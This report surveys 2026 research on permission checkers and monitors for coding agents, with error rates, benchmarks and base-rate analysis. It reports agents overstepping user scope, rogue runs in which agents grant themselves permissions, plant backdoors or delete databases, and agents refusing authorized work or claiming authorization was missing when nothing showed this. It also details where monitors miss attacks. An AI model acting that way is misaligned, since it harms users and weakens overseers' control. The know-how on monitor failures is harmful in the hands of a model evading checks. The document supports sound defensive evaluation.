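In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published the permission-checking study, which is separate from the one on skill hubs. It measures how much of the problem comes from missing rules and how much from checkers failing to apply the rules they have. The researchers ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on AmPermBench's 128 tasks and on 244 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text to try to divert an agent from banking or Slack tasks. Each task ran in a fresh container, and a logging layer recorded every action that reached a checker and the verdict.

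The table shows the results on the AmPermBench tasks, where the answer key determined which actions were out of scope.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved (miss rate) | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked (false-block rate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 15 of 49 (31%) |

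Claude Code's checker blocked out-of-scope actions slightly more often than authorized ones, and the other two did the reverse, but none of the differences was statistically significant (p ≥ 0.32 for each). Claude Code looks strict and Codex lenient, but neither clearly distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorized ones.

The samples are too small to prove that the checkers couldn't tell authorized actions from out-of-scope ones. By a rough calculation that treats the actions as independent, Claude Code's true blocking rate could be about 30 percentage points higher for out-of-scope actions than for authorized ones. For Codex, with 200 actions, the rate is unlikely to be more than about 5 points higher. The figures also can't be used to rank the products, because each checker reviewed its own agent's proposals.

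The agents had trouble with vague requests too. They proposed an out-of-scope action at most 3% of the time when a request named its target, but when it gave a range of tickets, Claude Code did so 38% of the time, Codex 63% and Qwen Code 34%. Vague requests therefore most need a judge's check, but they also give the judge the least information about what was authorized.

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope labels depended on rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any earlier command. Such a rule might limit the work to one owner, one software component or one environment. Codex's checker rarely detected that a rule was missing. When the researchers resubmitted the 84 out-of-scope actions under the original requests, it rated 74 as authorized. Anthropic has seen a related problem in its classifier, which identifies the danger but misjudges the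 user's consent.

### Why changing the threshold does not help

Operators who see too many false alarms usually raise the threshold. That works if harmful actions tend to get higher suspicion scores than benign ones. If both kinds of action have the same distribution of scores, any threshold blocks the same share of each, so the miss rate and the false-block rate again add up to 100%.

A judge's two error rates would add up to about 100% if it guessed at random, and to zero if it were perfect. The checkers' results were close to guessing, with sums of about 91% for Claude Code, 103% for Codex and 111% for Qwen Code. For the AmPermBench actions that reached auto mode's judge, the sum is 102%. Sums slightly above 100% are probably due to chance. Codex seems to be at the lenient end of the trade-off between the two errors, with Claude Code nearer the middle.

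An alarm from such a judge only slightly raises the probability that an action was out of scope. Claude Code's checker blocked 30 actions in the AmPermBench tasks, and 11 of them (37%) were out of scope. Of all the actions it reviewed, 32% were out of scope, so a random selection of 30 would have included about 10.

A score can be somewhat informative and still be a poor guide to authorization. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies a score meant to catch prompt injections by measuring how far outside text, rather than the user's request, drove an agent's action. But an agent told to send money to Alice may have to look up her account number with a banking tool, so outside text influences a transfer that the user asked for.

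One experiment used 24 matched cases in which the authorized action stayed the same and only the source of one required value changed. Moving that value from the user's message to a legitimate tool result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorized one, such as a transfer to an unapproved recipient.

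They then tried every possible threshold. The thresholds that flagged no authorized actions caught only 12 of the 48 unauthorized ones with one scoring model and 18 with the other. Lower thresholds caught more but flagged authorized actions again. Unauthorized actions scored somewhat worse on average, but the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

AttriGuard, a more elaborate guardrail, did no better overall. It checks whether the agent would still propose an action if outside text had less control over the agent, and sends some of the remaining actions to a further review. It blocked 113 of 240 authorized attempts and 87 of 240 unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The review was stricter on unauthorized actions, but fewer of them reached it.

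### A stronger model

Yang and colleagues next sent the recorded actions back to the checkers without running them, changing one condition at a time. If the checkers' judgment was the problem, a stronger model from the same company should have helped.

Changing the checker's model did not reduce misses for two of the products. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and 82 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen Code's checker missed 25 of 35 with its default model and 26 with a larger Qwen model. With Claude Code, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1.

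Claude Code's checker works in two stages. A short first stage approves actions that seem safe and passes the rest to a second stage, which reasons before it decides. Opus 5.5 refused all 197 second-stage requests, and each refusal counted as a block because it gave no verdict. According to Yang and colleagues, the whole reduction in misses came from these refusals.

The checker blocked 23 of the 224 authorized actions from the prompt-injection tasks (10%) with the default model and 134 (60%) with Opus 5.5. Someone who tested Opus 5.5 only on out-of-scope actions would have seen the miss rate fall from 42% to 4% and might have shipped it.

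Blocking when there is no verdict is sensible because an attacker could otherwise get an action approved by making the checker fail. But a refusal gives no information about whether the action was authorized, and an evaluation that records it as an ordinary block hides the fault. The request format probably caused the refusals here. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues added a version for Opus 5.5 with one second-stage field renamed, and report the refusals only for the original version.

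In that separate test, nine models used the same checking procedure, based on Qwen Code's, on the same 227 actions. Across ten settings, counting the renamed version, miss rates under the original requests ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated the two classes missed 29% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of authorized ones. That is much better than chance, though still poor for a checker that runs unattended. A model can therefore sometimes guess an unstated rule, perhaps because people who ask for a cleanup usually mean their own files.

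### More information about the targets

The researchers used the common procedure to test whether a checker makes fewer mistakes when given more context, such as who owns a file. They first added the output of earlier commands, and then the current attributes of each target, such as its owner and status.

The miss rate across all ten settings hardly changed. It was 58% with the default input, 62% with command outputs added, and 59% with target attributes added as well. The false-block rate fell from 25% to 16%. The extra facts apparently helped the checkers recognize some legitimate work, but didn't help them recognize overreach.

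Knowing that a colleague owns a file rules out deleting it only if the user limited the job to their own files. Without that limit, the owner's name doesn't settle whether the deletion was authorized, and models used it differently. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

### A stated scope

The third change added one sentence to each request saying what the user permitted. In a cleanup task, for example, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to the authentication component. The sentence gave these conditions but did not list the permitted files, so the checker still had to work out whether each target met them.

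The checkers of all three products improved sharply on the same recorded actions. The baselines differ slightly from those in the earlier table because the researchers reran the original requests.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
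| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. Their sum dropped from 109% to 10% for Claude Code and from 109% to 22% for Qwen Code. The range for Codex covers two runs. Codex's drop in false blocks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), but all the other changes were clearly significant.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When each product reran the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file and its checker kept blocking it. Much of the checkers' difficulty had begun when agents guessed what the user meant.

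This experiment is somewhat circular because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, which gave the checkers the rules that defined a correct answer. The results show that the checkers can usually apply a complete rule, and that missing rules caused most of their errors on these tasks. The experiment didn't test how well a checker would do with the partial, outdated or mistaken rules that people actually write, or measure how often real requests leave out a rule that matters.

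Claude Code's results also rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, so one changed verdict moves the miss rate by about 4 points. In three runs on these actions under the original requests, the same checker missed 13, 10 and 16. A fall to 2 misses is too large to be explained by that variation, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. All the out-of-scope actions came from one benchmark and from honest requests, so the study does not show how the checkers would cope with an attacker who studies them.

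A much larger test also found that clear rules reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 models on general policy rules, such as whether an action permanently deletes data or reads credentials. Most were decision models, which return a probability for each question instead of text. Adding examples and counterexamples to one-sentence definitions raised recall for all 23 and lowered the false-positive rate for 21. One model, Jev 1.14, interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions with the short definitions. With the fuller ones, it interrupted 12 and caught more of the hazards.

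Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells this kind of policy engine, and other language models wrote and labeled the test cases. The experiment is circular in the same way as Yang and colleagues', because the examples spelled out boundaries that the labelers had used. It also does not address permission, because the rules describe what an action does rather than what a particular user allowed, and Beno excluded a label from the error rates when the evidence in the tool call was not enough to determine whether a rule applied.

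### Errors that remain when the rule is known

A stated rule helps little if the checker can't tell what the target is. A command that cancels a job may contain only the job's identifier, with its owner recorded in an earlier listing. In the common procedure, the checker missed 55% of out-of-scope job cancellations before the scope was stated and 60% after. When it also saw command outputs, it missed 4%. Across all types of task, the miss rate with a stated scope was 9% with the default input, 2% with command outputs and 1% with target attributes as well. Without a stated scope, the same information did not reduce misses.

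The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read command outputs. Codex's checker reads shortened outputs and can look things up itself, yet it had the highest miss rate of the three, even when the scope was stated. It rates both how well the request authorizes an action and how much damage the action could do, and its ratings suggest that it missed many out-of-scope actions because it didn't consider them high-risk. In the second run with stated scopes, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

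Codex's checker recognized that the user had not authorized these actions but allowed them because they seemed harmless enough. If a colleague's agent cancels someone's job, that person may consider it harmful, even if the job can be restarted.

Whether an action causes harm is a poor guide to whether it was authorized. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which they could overstep what the user had asked for. On matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when this would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not. A judge that looks only for harm would miss the second kind.

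Some models also keep blocking legitimate work after they have been told the rule. In the common procedure, GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 37% of authorized actions under the original requests and 38% when the scope was stated. Stating the scope reduced the blocking only when the model also got more information about the targets.

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, found much the same reluctance in agents. Their benchmark has 135 pairs of requests that are identical except for one piece of information about authorization. In one pair, the agent receives a memo with a request to email a client's contact list to a named person. The software adds a header that identifies the memo's author as either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. The agent should send the list in the first case and refuse in the second. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both requests correctly, so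 one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

SudoBench tests agents rather than separate judges, so a failure on an authorized request means that the agent did not do the work. When agents had full authorization information, 15% of these failures came from agents that ran out of turns, which has nothing to do with authorization. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about judges, but they do show how language models use authorization information.

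Without that information, the two halves of a pair look identical to the agent. Ten models passed only 5.8% of the pairs on average, and did so through chance variation in their answers. They carried out both requests in 55% of the pairs. Labeling the source of each document and listing what the user was allowed to do raised the pass rate to 49%. Almost all of the gain came from refusing unauthorized requests, which the models did 86% of the time, up from 40%. They still failed 37% of the authorized requests, barely fewer than before.

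Siu and colleagues also calculated that the pass rate would reach only 63% even if the surrounding software blocked every unauthorized action, because software can't make an agent carry out work it has declined.

In 22% of 500 failures examined on authorized requests, the agent refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, and cited no problem with the authorization. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing, although nothing it had been shown indicated this. With source labels alone, sensitivity accounted for 27% of the failures and unfounded claims of missing authorization for 4%. With the list of permitted actions added, sensitivity fell to 18%, but unfounded claims rose to 15% because the models misread the list.

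## What monitor benchmarks measure and find

Published false-positive rates for language-model judges range from 0% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from the benign items researchers chose for their tests, though some judges are also better than others. A benchmark can show how a judge treats legitimate privileged operations only if its benign items include some, and few benchmarks include many.

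Most of the models in these benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

The widest comparison of models is *AutoMonitor-Bench*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from those behind the skill-hub and permission studies. They gave 22 models 3,010 samples, each consisting of a task and another model's answer, sometimes with its reasoning. Each model acted as the judge, which they call a monitor, and had to say whether the answer contained misbehavior. Half of the answers did, and each of those was paired with a benign answer to the same task, so a judge could not score well just by flagging suspicious topics.

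Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates. The correlation between the two rates was -0.54, which accounts for only about 29% of the variation, so the models differ in skill as well as strictness. Grok-4-Fast and GLM-4.7 did fairly well on both measures, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged a large share of benign answers.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. One version asked only for a verdict. Another asked the judge to name the kind of misbehavior, rate its severity and quote exact evidence from the answer. The second version made three of the four models with detailed results less careful about reporting misbehavior, even though it told judges to report none if the evidence was insufficient.

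| Judge model | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, evidence required | Misses, verdict only | Misses, evidence required |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 50% | 36% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 53% | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 58% | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% | 36% | 30% | 20% |

For the first three models, false alarms rose by more than misses fell. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both. Showing GPT-4o-mini a few labeled examples instead had a similar effect, halving its miss rate to 18% but raising its false-alarm rate to 48%.

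Yang and colleagues suggest that asking a judge for evidence leads it to over-interpret, especially when an answer contains suspicious text that is easy to quote. Across all their models, false alarms rose most sharply in the category "Safety & Permission Violations". The four models above fit that pattern only loosely, with false-alarm rates rising by an average of 13 percentage points in that category, 12 in specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in a task) and 10 in sycophancy and bias. The longer prompt also required the judge to identify "any misbehavior", which could have raised false alarms even without the demand for quotes.

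The harmful items in this category are bad answers to harmful requests, along with insecure code. The benign items are the answers that human raters preferred and secure versions of the same code. A preferred answer is only the better of two, so some of the "benign" answers may be harmful. Despite the category's name, none of the items are administrators' work. AutoMonitor-Bench therefore does not test how judges respond to operations such as a certificate renewal, which involves key files and root commands that a judge could quote to justify an alarm.

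### Administrator work in system logs

AuditBench includes some administrator work. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. They built it from 51 scenarios recorded in Linux and Windows machine logs and tested five models on it. In the triage task, a model has to say whether a log shows an attack. Ten of the scenarios contain an attack and 15 are benign. In one benign scenario, a user does routine maintenance from the command line, updating packages, checking storage, creating files and inspecting processes. Five other benign scenarios cover the activity around alerts that an existing attack detector raised by mistake.

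The researchers recorded some of the scenarios on their own virtual machines and took the rest from a public dataset by DARPA, the US defense research agency. They split each log into chunks of 400 lines and counted every flagged chunk of a benign log as a false positive.

| Model | Benign chunks flagged, researchers' machines | Benign chunks flagged, DARPA data |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 21 (0%) | 12 of 145 (8%) |
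| GPT-5 | 3 of 21 (14%) | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 of 21 (0%) | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 of 21 (86%) | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 of 21 (86%) | 116 of 145 (80%) |

Anand and colleagues give no separate rate for the maintenance session, but their other results show how four of the models classified it. When they enlarged the chunks to 1,600 lines, the whole session fit into one chunk, and both Gemini models flagged every benign chunk, including that one. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 flagged none of the benign activity from the researchers' machines, which included the session. GPT-5 mini also missed three of the five attacks recorded there, but Llama 4 caught all five. One session is weak evidence about administrator work in general, but Llama 4's result shows that a judge can pass such work and still catch attacks.

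The Gemini models detected all ten attacks, but this is weak evidence of skill because a model gets credit for an attack if it flags any chunk of that log. The shortest attack log in the DARPA data spans three chunks, so a model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would flag at least one of them 99% of the time. GPT-5 also caught all five DARPA attacks but flagged only 8% of the benign chunks, so its result reflects skill at telling attacks from benign activity.

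The same two models' results depended heavily on the log format. By default, the models read condensed logs in which each line describes one action linking a process, a file or a network connection. When they read the raw logs of the same five benign scenarios from the researchers' machines, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 7 of 32 chunks (22%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 2 (6%). Both still caught the three attacks that had usable raw logs.

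The choice of threshold mattered just as much for Llama 4. The models rated suspicion as low, medium or high, and the researchers counted only "high" as an alarm. Counting "medium" as well would have raised Llama 4's false-positive rate across both sets of logs from 14% to 81% without catching any more attacks.

To find out what triggered the false alarms, Anand and colleagues read the models' explanations for 19 false positives shared by at least four of the five models. In 18 of them, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or scheduled tasks. In 17, they cited the sequence of events, such as which program had started which. One case was a scheduled task named clear_logs that ran a batch file named DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat under SYSTEM, the most powerful built-in account on Windows. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name the "most damning evidence". Intruders delete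 logs to cover their tracks, but administrators also delete old logs to free up space and tend to give the job an obvious name.

Four of the 19 cases were hard to label without knowing the organization. They included disabled integrity checks and a change to a mail program's spam settings, which a careful analyst might also want to look into. The 19 cases are unusual because most false alarms in the benchmark came from only one or two models each, so a second model would often have disagreed with the first.

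### Language models against fixed rules

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for a language-model judge. Its benchmark consists of step-by-step records of coding agents at work. In some runs the agent goes rogue partway through, for example by giving itself extra permissions, installing a backdoor or deleting a database. Each rogue run is paired with a clean run, in which an agent does the same task properly. The judge sees one proposed step at a time, along with the steps before it. A clean run counts as a false alarm if the judge objects to any step.

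The main test used 108 rogue and 108 clean runs based on incidents the researchers had not used to develop their detectors. A judge using GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 6 of the clean ones (5.6%). The same judge using o4-mini caught 88% of the rogue runs and flagged 1 clean one (0.9%). A guard with 847 fixed text patterns caught 86.1% of the rogue runs and flagged 84 of the clean ones (77.8%).

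Even the pattern guard's recall was mostly luck. On average, it raised its alarm five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because it was reacting to ordinary code, so it would have stopped most of those runs even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The language model usually raised its alarm at the step where the agent first overstepped. This is good evidence that a judge that considers the task can raise far fewer false alarms than rules that match text.

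Results were much less favorable in a test on real software. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied tools that agents call to search the web, query databases or manage files. They collected Python tools from three public platforms and set aside 1,147 code repositories as a benign test set. They planted malicious code in 5,727 other tools, which still did their advertised jobs but also, for instance, stole credentials. They ran six scanners on both sets. The overall rates below are averages of their results for each type of tool and attack.

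| Scanner | Method | Benign repositories flagged | Tools with planted attacks flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 0% | 0.3% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Language model | 0.6% | 37% |
| Semgrep | Fixed rules | 17% | 43% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | Language model | 36% | 37% |
| Tencent A.I.G | Language model | 38% | 37% |
| Bandit | Fixed rules | 63% | 86% |

In most categories of tool, the Tencent and AntGroup scanners flagged between 30% and just over 50% of the benign repositories. Neither flagged the planted attacks any more often than that, so an alarm from either scanner was almost no evidence of an attack. The comparison is rough because the benign rates are for repositories and the attack rates are for tools. In a third set, made up of tools written solely to do harm, AntGroup's scanner flagged only 15%, less than half the rate at which it flagged benign repositories.

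Cisco's scanner caught as many planted attacks as the other two while flagging only 7 of the 1,147 benign repositories. It seems to have flagged so few because it checks for fewer kinds of attack. It caught at least 80% of the attacks that sent files or user data to an outside server or downloaded a program, but none of those that hijacked the machine's graphics processor or inserted false records into a database. That coverage might be enough for an operator concerned mainly about data theft.

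All three of these scanners use language models, but their false-positive rates range from under 1% to 38%. Semgrep, a rule-based scanner, raised fewer false alarms than two of them. StepShield compares one good judge with one set of patterns that raises false alarms very often, so its result can't support a general claim that language models beat rules.

Hu and colleagues assumed that the public tools were benign, but a few may not have been. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen tools that at least one scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behavior. The share of malicious tools among those flagged is therefore probably below 2%. As with the skill hubs, some alarms may still have pointed to real weaknesses in non-malicious tools, but the researchers did not count these.

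### Why the benign half decides the result

StepShield also tested the same detectors on a second, larger set of 639 rogue runs and 639 clean ones. Their ranking on the clean runs reversed, which shows how much a judge's score depends on the benign items.

| Detector | Clean runs flagged, main test (108) | Clean runs flagged, larger set (639) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language-model judge | 5.6% | 36.4% |
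| Pattern guard | 77.8% | 18.6% |

The judge's recall also fell, from 95% to 62%. Felicia and colleagues consider the main test fairer because they had developed the patterns on the same templates that produced the larger set, which gave the pattern guard an unfair advantage there. That explains why the pattern guard improved, but not why the language model, which has no patterns to tune, became more than six times as likely to flag a clean run. The researchers say that the clean runs in the larger set were artificially hard for the language model, but they don't explain why. The judge flagged 6% of clean runs in the main test and 36% in the larger set. Readers can't tell which set their own agents resemble, so they can't predict how often the judge would interrupt them.

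Both sets may be easier for a language model to judge than real work. Language models wrote the clean runs, under instructions to do each task properly. Another model then classified every run, and people reviewed those where it disagreed with the intended label. Runs that failed the review were generated again. Clean runs that looked suspicious to the classifying model were therefore more likely to be replaced, whereas a real administrator's commands get no such screening before a judge sees them.

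A benign set can also be too easy because it contains nothing sensitive. In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report that their judge caught all 78 malicious skills and flagged none of 22 benign ones. The labeled skills come from a companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 22 benign skills, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%. Their comparison with other detectors also contradicts the report of no false alarms, because it lists a precision of 0.96 for the judge, which would mean about three false alarms among the 22, or 14%.

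The benign skills hardly do anything risky. The judge rates each skill from 0 to 3 on several scales. The skills in which it found no issue averaged 0.32 for the sensitivity of their data, 0.14 for how hard their actions are to undo, and 0.05 for how far any damage could spread. Hossain and colleagues describe such skills as read-only and self-contained. Their scale gives private keys the maximum sensitivity of 3, so a skill that renews certificates would score far above the average benign skill in the test.

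The platform's judge correctly cleared all 22 harmless skills, but 39% of the 1,299 evaluations of public skills on the platform's live leaderboard rated the skill as vulnerable. That label covers any skill of medium risk or above, a much looser standard than malice, and nobody has established how many of the ratings are correct. The figure is close to the 37% of skills that ClawHub's own language-model scanner had labeled suspicious in Xiong and Zhang's audit.

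A larger benign set reduces the statistical uncertainty in a false-alarm rate, but the rate still applies only to skills like those tested. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested an analyzer called SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills. It caught 250 of the malicious ones and flagged none of the benign ones. Instead of a language-model judge, SkillFortify uses formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving what a program can do) to check whether a skill could reach anything beyond what it declares. Its true false-alarm rate on skills like these is probably below 1.5%, but the benign skills came from curated clean sources, which may not resemble a public hub.

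Bhardwaj also reports that tracing how information flows through a skill detected nothing that simple pattern matching had missed, so the test in effect measured pattern matching. Bandit also matches patterns, and it flagged 63% of the real repositories in the MalTool study. The two tools use different patterns, so the gap is not due to the test items alone, but a score of 0% on curated skills is weak evidence of how a tool would score on what people upload to public platforms.

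The benchmark by Guo and colleagues has 4,000 benign skills, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 5% to within about 0.7 percentage points. This precision is useful for comparing two detectors on the same set, but it doesn't make the set more representative of the work an organization's agents do.

Training a judge on the same kind of items used to test it can make its results look better still and hide failures on other kinds of items. AutoMonitor-Bench trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recognize insecure code. On new samples of the same kind, its false-alarm rate fell from 40% to 3% and its miss rate from 15% to 0.3%. On coding tasks where the misbehavior was gaming the task, its false-alarm rate fell from 47% to 1%, but its miss rate rose from 43% to 90%, because it had almost stopped flagging anything.

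Two studies tested Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. In the skill-hub study, it blocked between 7% and 14% of benign skills, most of them synthetic. In the MalTool study, Hu and colleagues found that a tool from AI-Infra-Guard blocked 38% of real repositories. The two studies scanned different kinds of add-ons and may have used different models and blocking rules, so whether the benign items were synthetic or real explains only part of the difference.

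Tests that use realistic, sensitive benign items mostly give higher false-alarm rates than the best results above. The rates were about 19% for ClawHub's scanner on skills that needed no review, 24% and 41% for two of the better skill detectors on benign skills that had previously been mislabeled as malware, and 10% to 37% for the permission checkers on authorized operations work. The samples are small and each study defines a false alarm differently, but the items are closer to an administrator's work than a set of read-only skills is.

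## How rare attacks turn a low false-positive rate into mostly false alarms

When attacks are rare, even a judge with a low false-positive rate raises mostly false alarms, because it examines far more benign operations than harmful ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins.

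The paper illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, would make 20 of those records harmful, a base rate of 0.002%. If a detector caught every harmful record and flagged only 1 benign record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of the harmful records, that share would fall only to 58%. But if it flagged 1 benign record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every harmful record.

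Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful a detector can be. Several detectors with published results had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for Axelsson's hypothetical site. Axelsson assumed the site's traffic figures, but the argument holds wherever benign records vastly outnumber harmful ones.

### How precision depends on the base rate

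The same reasoning gives a formula for any judge. Suppose a judge examines N operations. The number of harmful ones is N × base rate, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its recall. The number of benign ones is N × (1 − base rate), and it flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so N cancels out:

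Precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The formula works only if the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that are flagged. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that some papers use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, and others use it for the miss rate.

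The GPT-4.1-mini judge in the StepShield benchmark had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. If 8.1% of items are harmful, its precision is 0.0773 / (0.0773 + 0.0515), or about 60%. If 0.1% are harmful, its precision falls to 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.05594), or about 1.7%. The table compares this strict judge with a more lenient one that has the recall (83%) and false-positive rate (0.4%) Anthropic reported for auto mode.

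| Base rate | Precision of the strict judge | Precision of the lenient judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 94% | 99.5% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 2.0% |

Dividing real alarms by false ones makes the pattern easier to see:

Real alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-positive rate) × (harmful items / benign items)

An alarm from the strict judge multiplies the odds that an operation is harmful by 17, and an alarm from the lenient judge multiplies them by about 208. When 1 operation in 1,000 is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999, so most alarms from either judge are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be slightly lower than the base rate of harmful operations.

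*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of models that check citations for errors, reaches the same conclusion about this ratio. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%. More aggressive models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but their precision was below 3% because they also flagged more good ones.

The problem is often hard to see in benchmarks because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

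AlignmentCheck is a published monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B as the model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions from AgentDojo and 17% of benign ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be real. At that same rate, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, 32% of its alarms would be real on AgentDojo but only 5% on another benchmark, where it flagged 31% of benign sessions.

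Felicia and colleagues adjust for the base rate, but they assume quite a high one: 8.1%, the share of rogue runs they put into StepShield's full test set. They also base their estimate of 60% precision on the judge's good results in the main test. With its weaker results on the larger set of paired runs, its precision at the same base rate would be about 13%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to predict misbehavior, assumes that 8% of items are harmful. It calls a monitor informative if its miss rate is at most 25% and its precision is at least 70%. A monitor that barely met both conditions would have a precision below 3% if only 0.1% of items were harmful.

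### One day's review queue

Low precision matters most when people have to review the alarms. Suppose an organization's agents carry out 100,000 operations a day, 10 of which are attacks. Suppose also that its analysts have time to review 200 alarms a day, choose them at random, and recognize every attack they review. At Erbacher's figure of 12 alerts an hour per analyst, 200 reviews would take about 17 hours, or roughly a working day for two people.

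| Per day | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks flagged | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| False alarms | 5,599 | 400 |
| All alarms | 5,609 | 408 |
| Share of alarms reviewed | 3.6% | 49% |
| Attacks that reviewers see | 0.34 | 4.1 |

Reviewers see about four attacks a day with the lenient judge, but only about one every three days with the strict judge. The strict judge flags 15% more attacks but raises 14 times as many false alarms, so reviewers are much less likely to check any given attack it flags.

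When there are more alarms than reviewers can handle, the number of attacks they see is the number of reviews times the precision. Recall then matters only through its effect on precision. Analysts would see more attacks with the strict judge only if they could review more than about 4,880 alarms a day. At Erbacher's pace, that would take about 50 people working eight-hour days.

This compares two pairs of rates rather than two products. Auto mode's rates are per action, and StepShield's are per run. A run averages about 13 steps, so if the judge's mistakes were independent, 5.6% per run would be about 0.45% per step, close to auto mode's rate.

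Anthropic's figures allow a fairer comparison because they cover two versions of one judge tested on the same actions. The quick first stage of auto mode, used alone, had a recall of 93.4% and a false-positive rate of 8.5%. In this queue, reviewers would see 0.22 attacks a day with the first stage alone, compared with 4.1 with the full system.

The choice of unit can also make the problem look much worse than it is. Erbacher applied a false-positive rate of 0.37% to individual network packets at a site that received 2.5 terabytes a day. This works out to about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts at a time. Nobody would review packets one by one, and Erbacher notes that the problem is less severe when a detector examines whole sessions.

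### Changing the assumptions

The number of attacks is the least certain figure in the example. With 1 attack a day instead of 10, reviewers would see 0.03 attacks a day with the strict judge and 0.41 with the lenient one. With 100 attacks a day, they would see 3.4 and 34. Reviewers see at least ten times as many attacks with the lenient judge in each case, so an organization can compare two judges without knowing its base rate, though it needs the base rate to predict how many of its alarms will be real.

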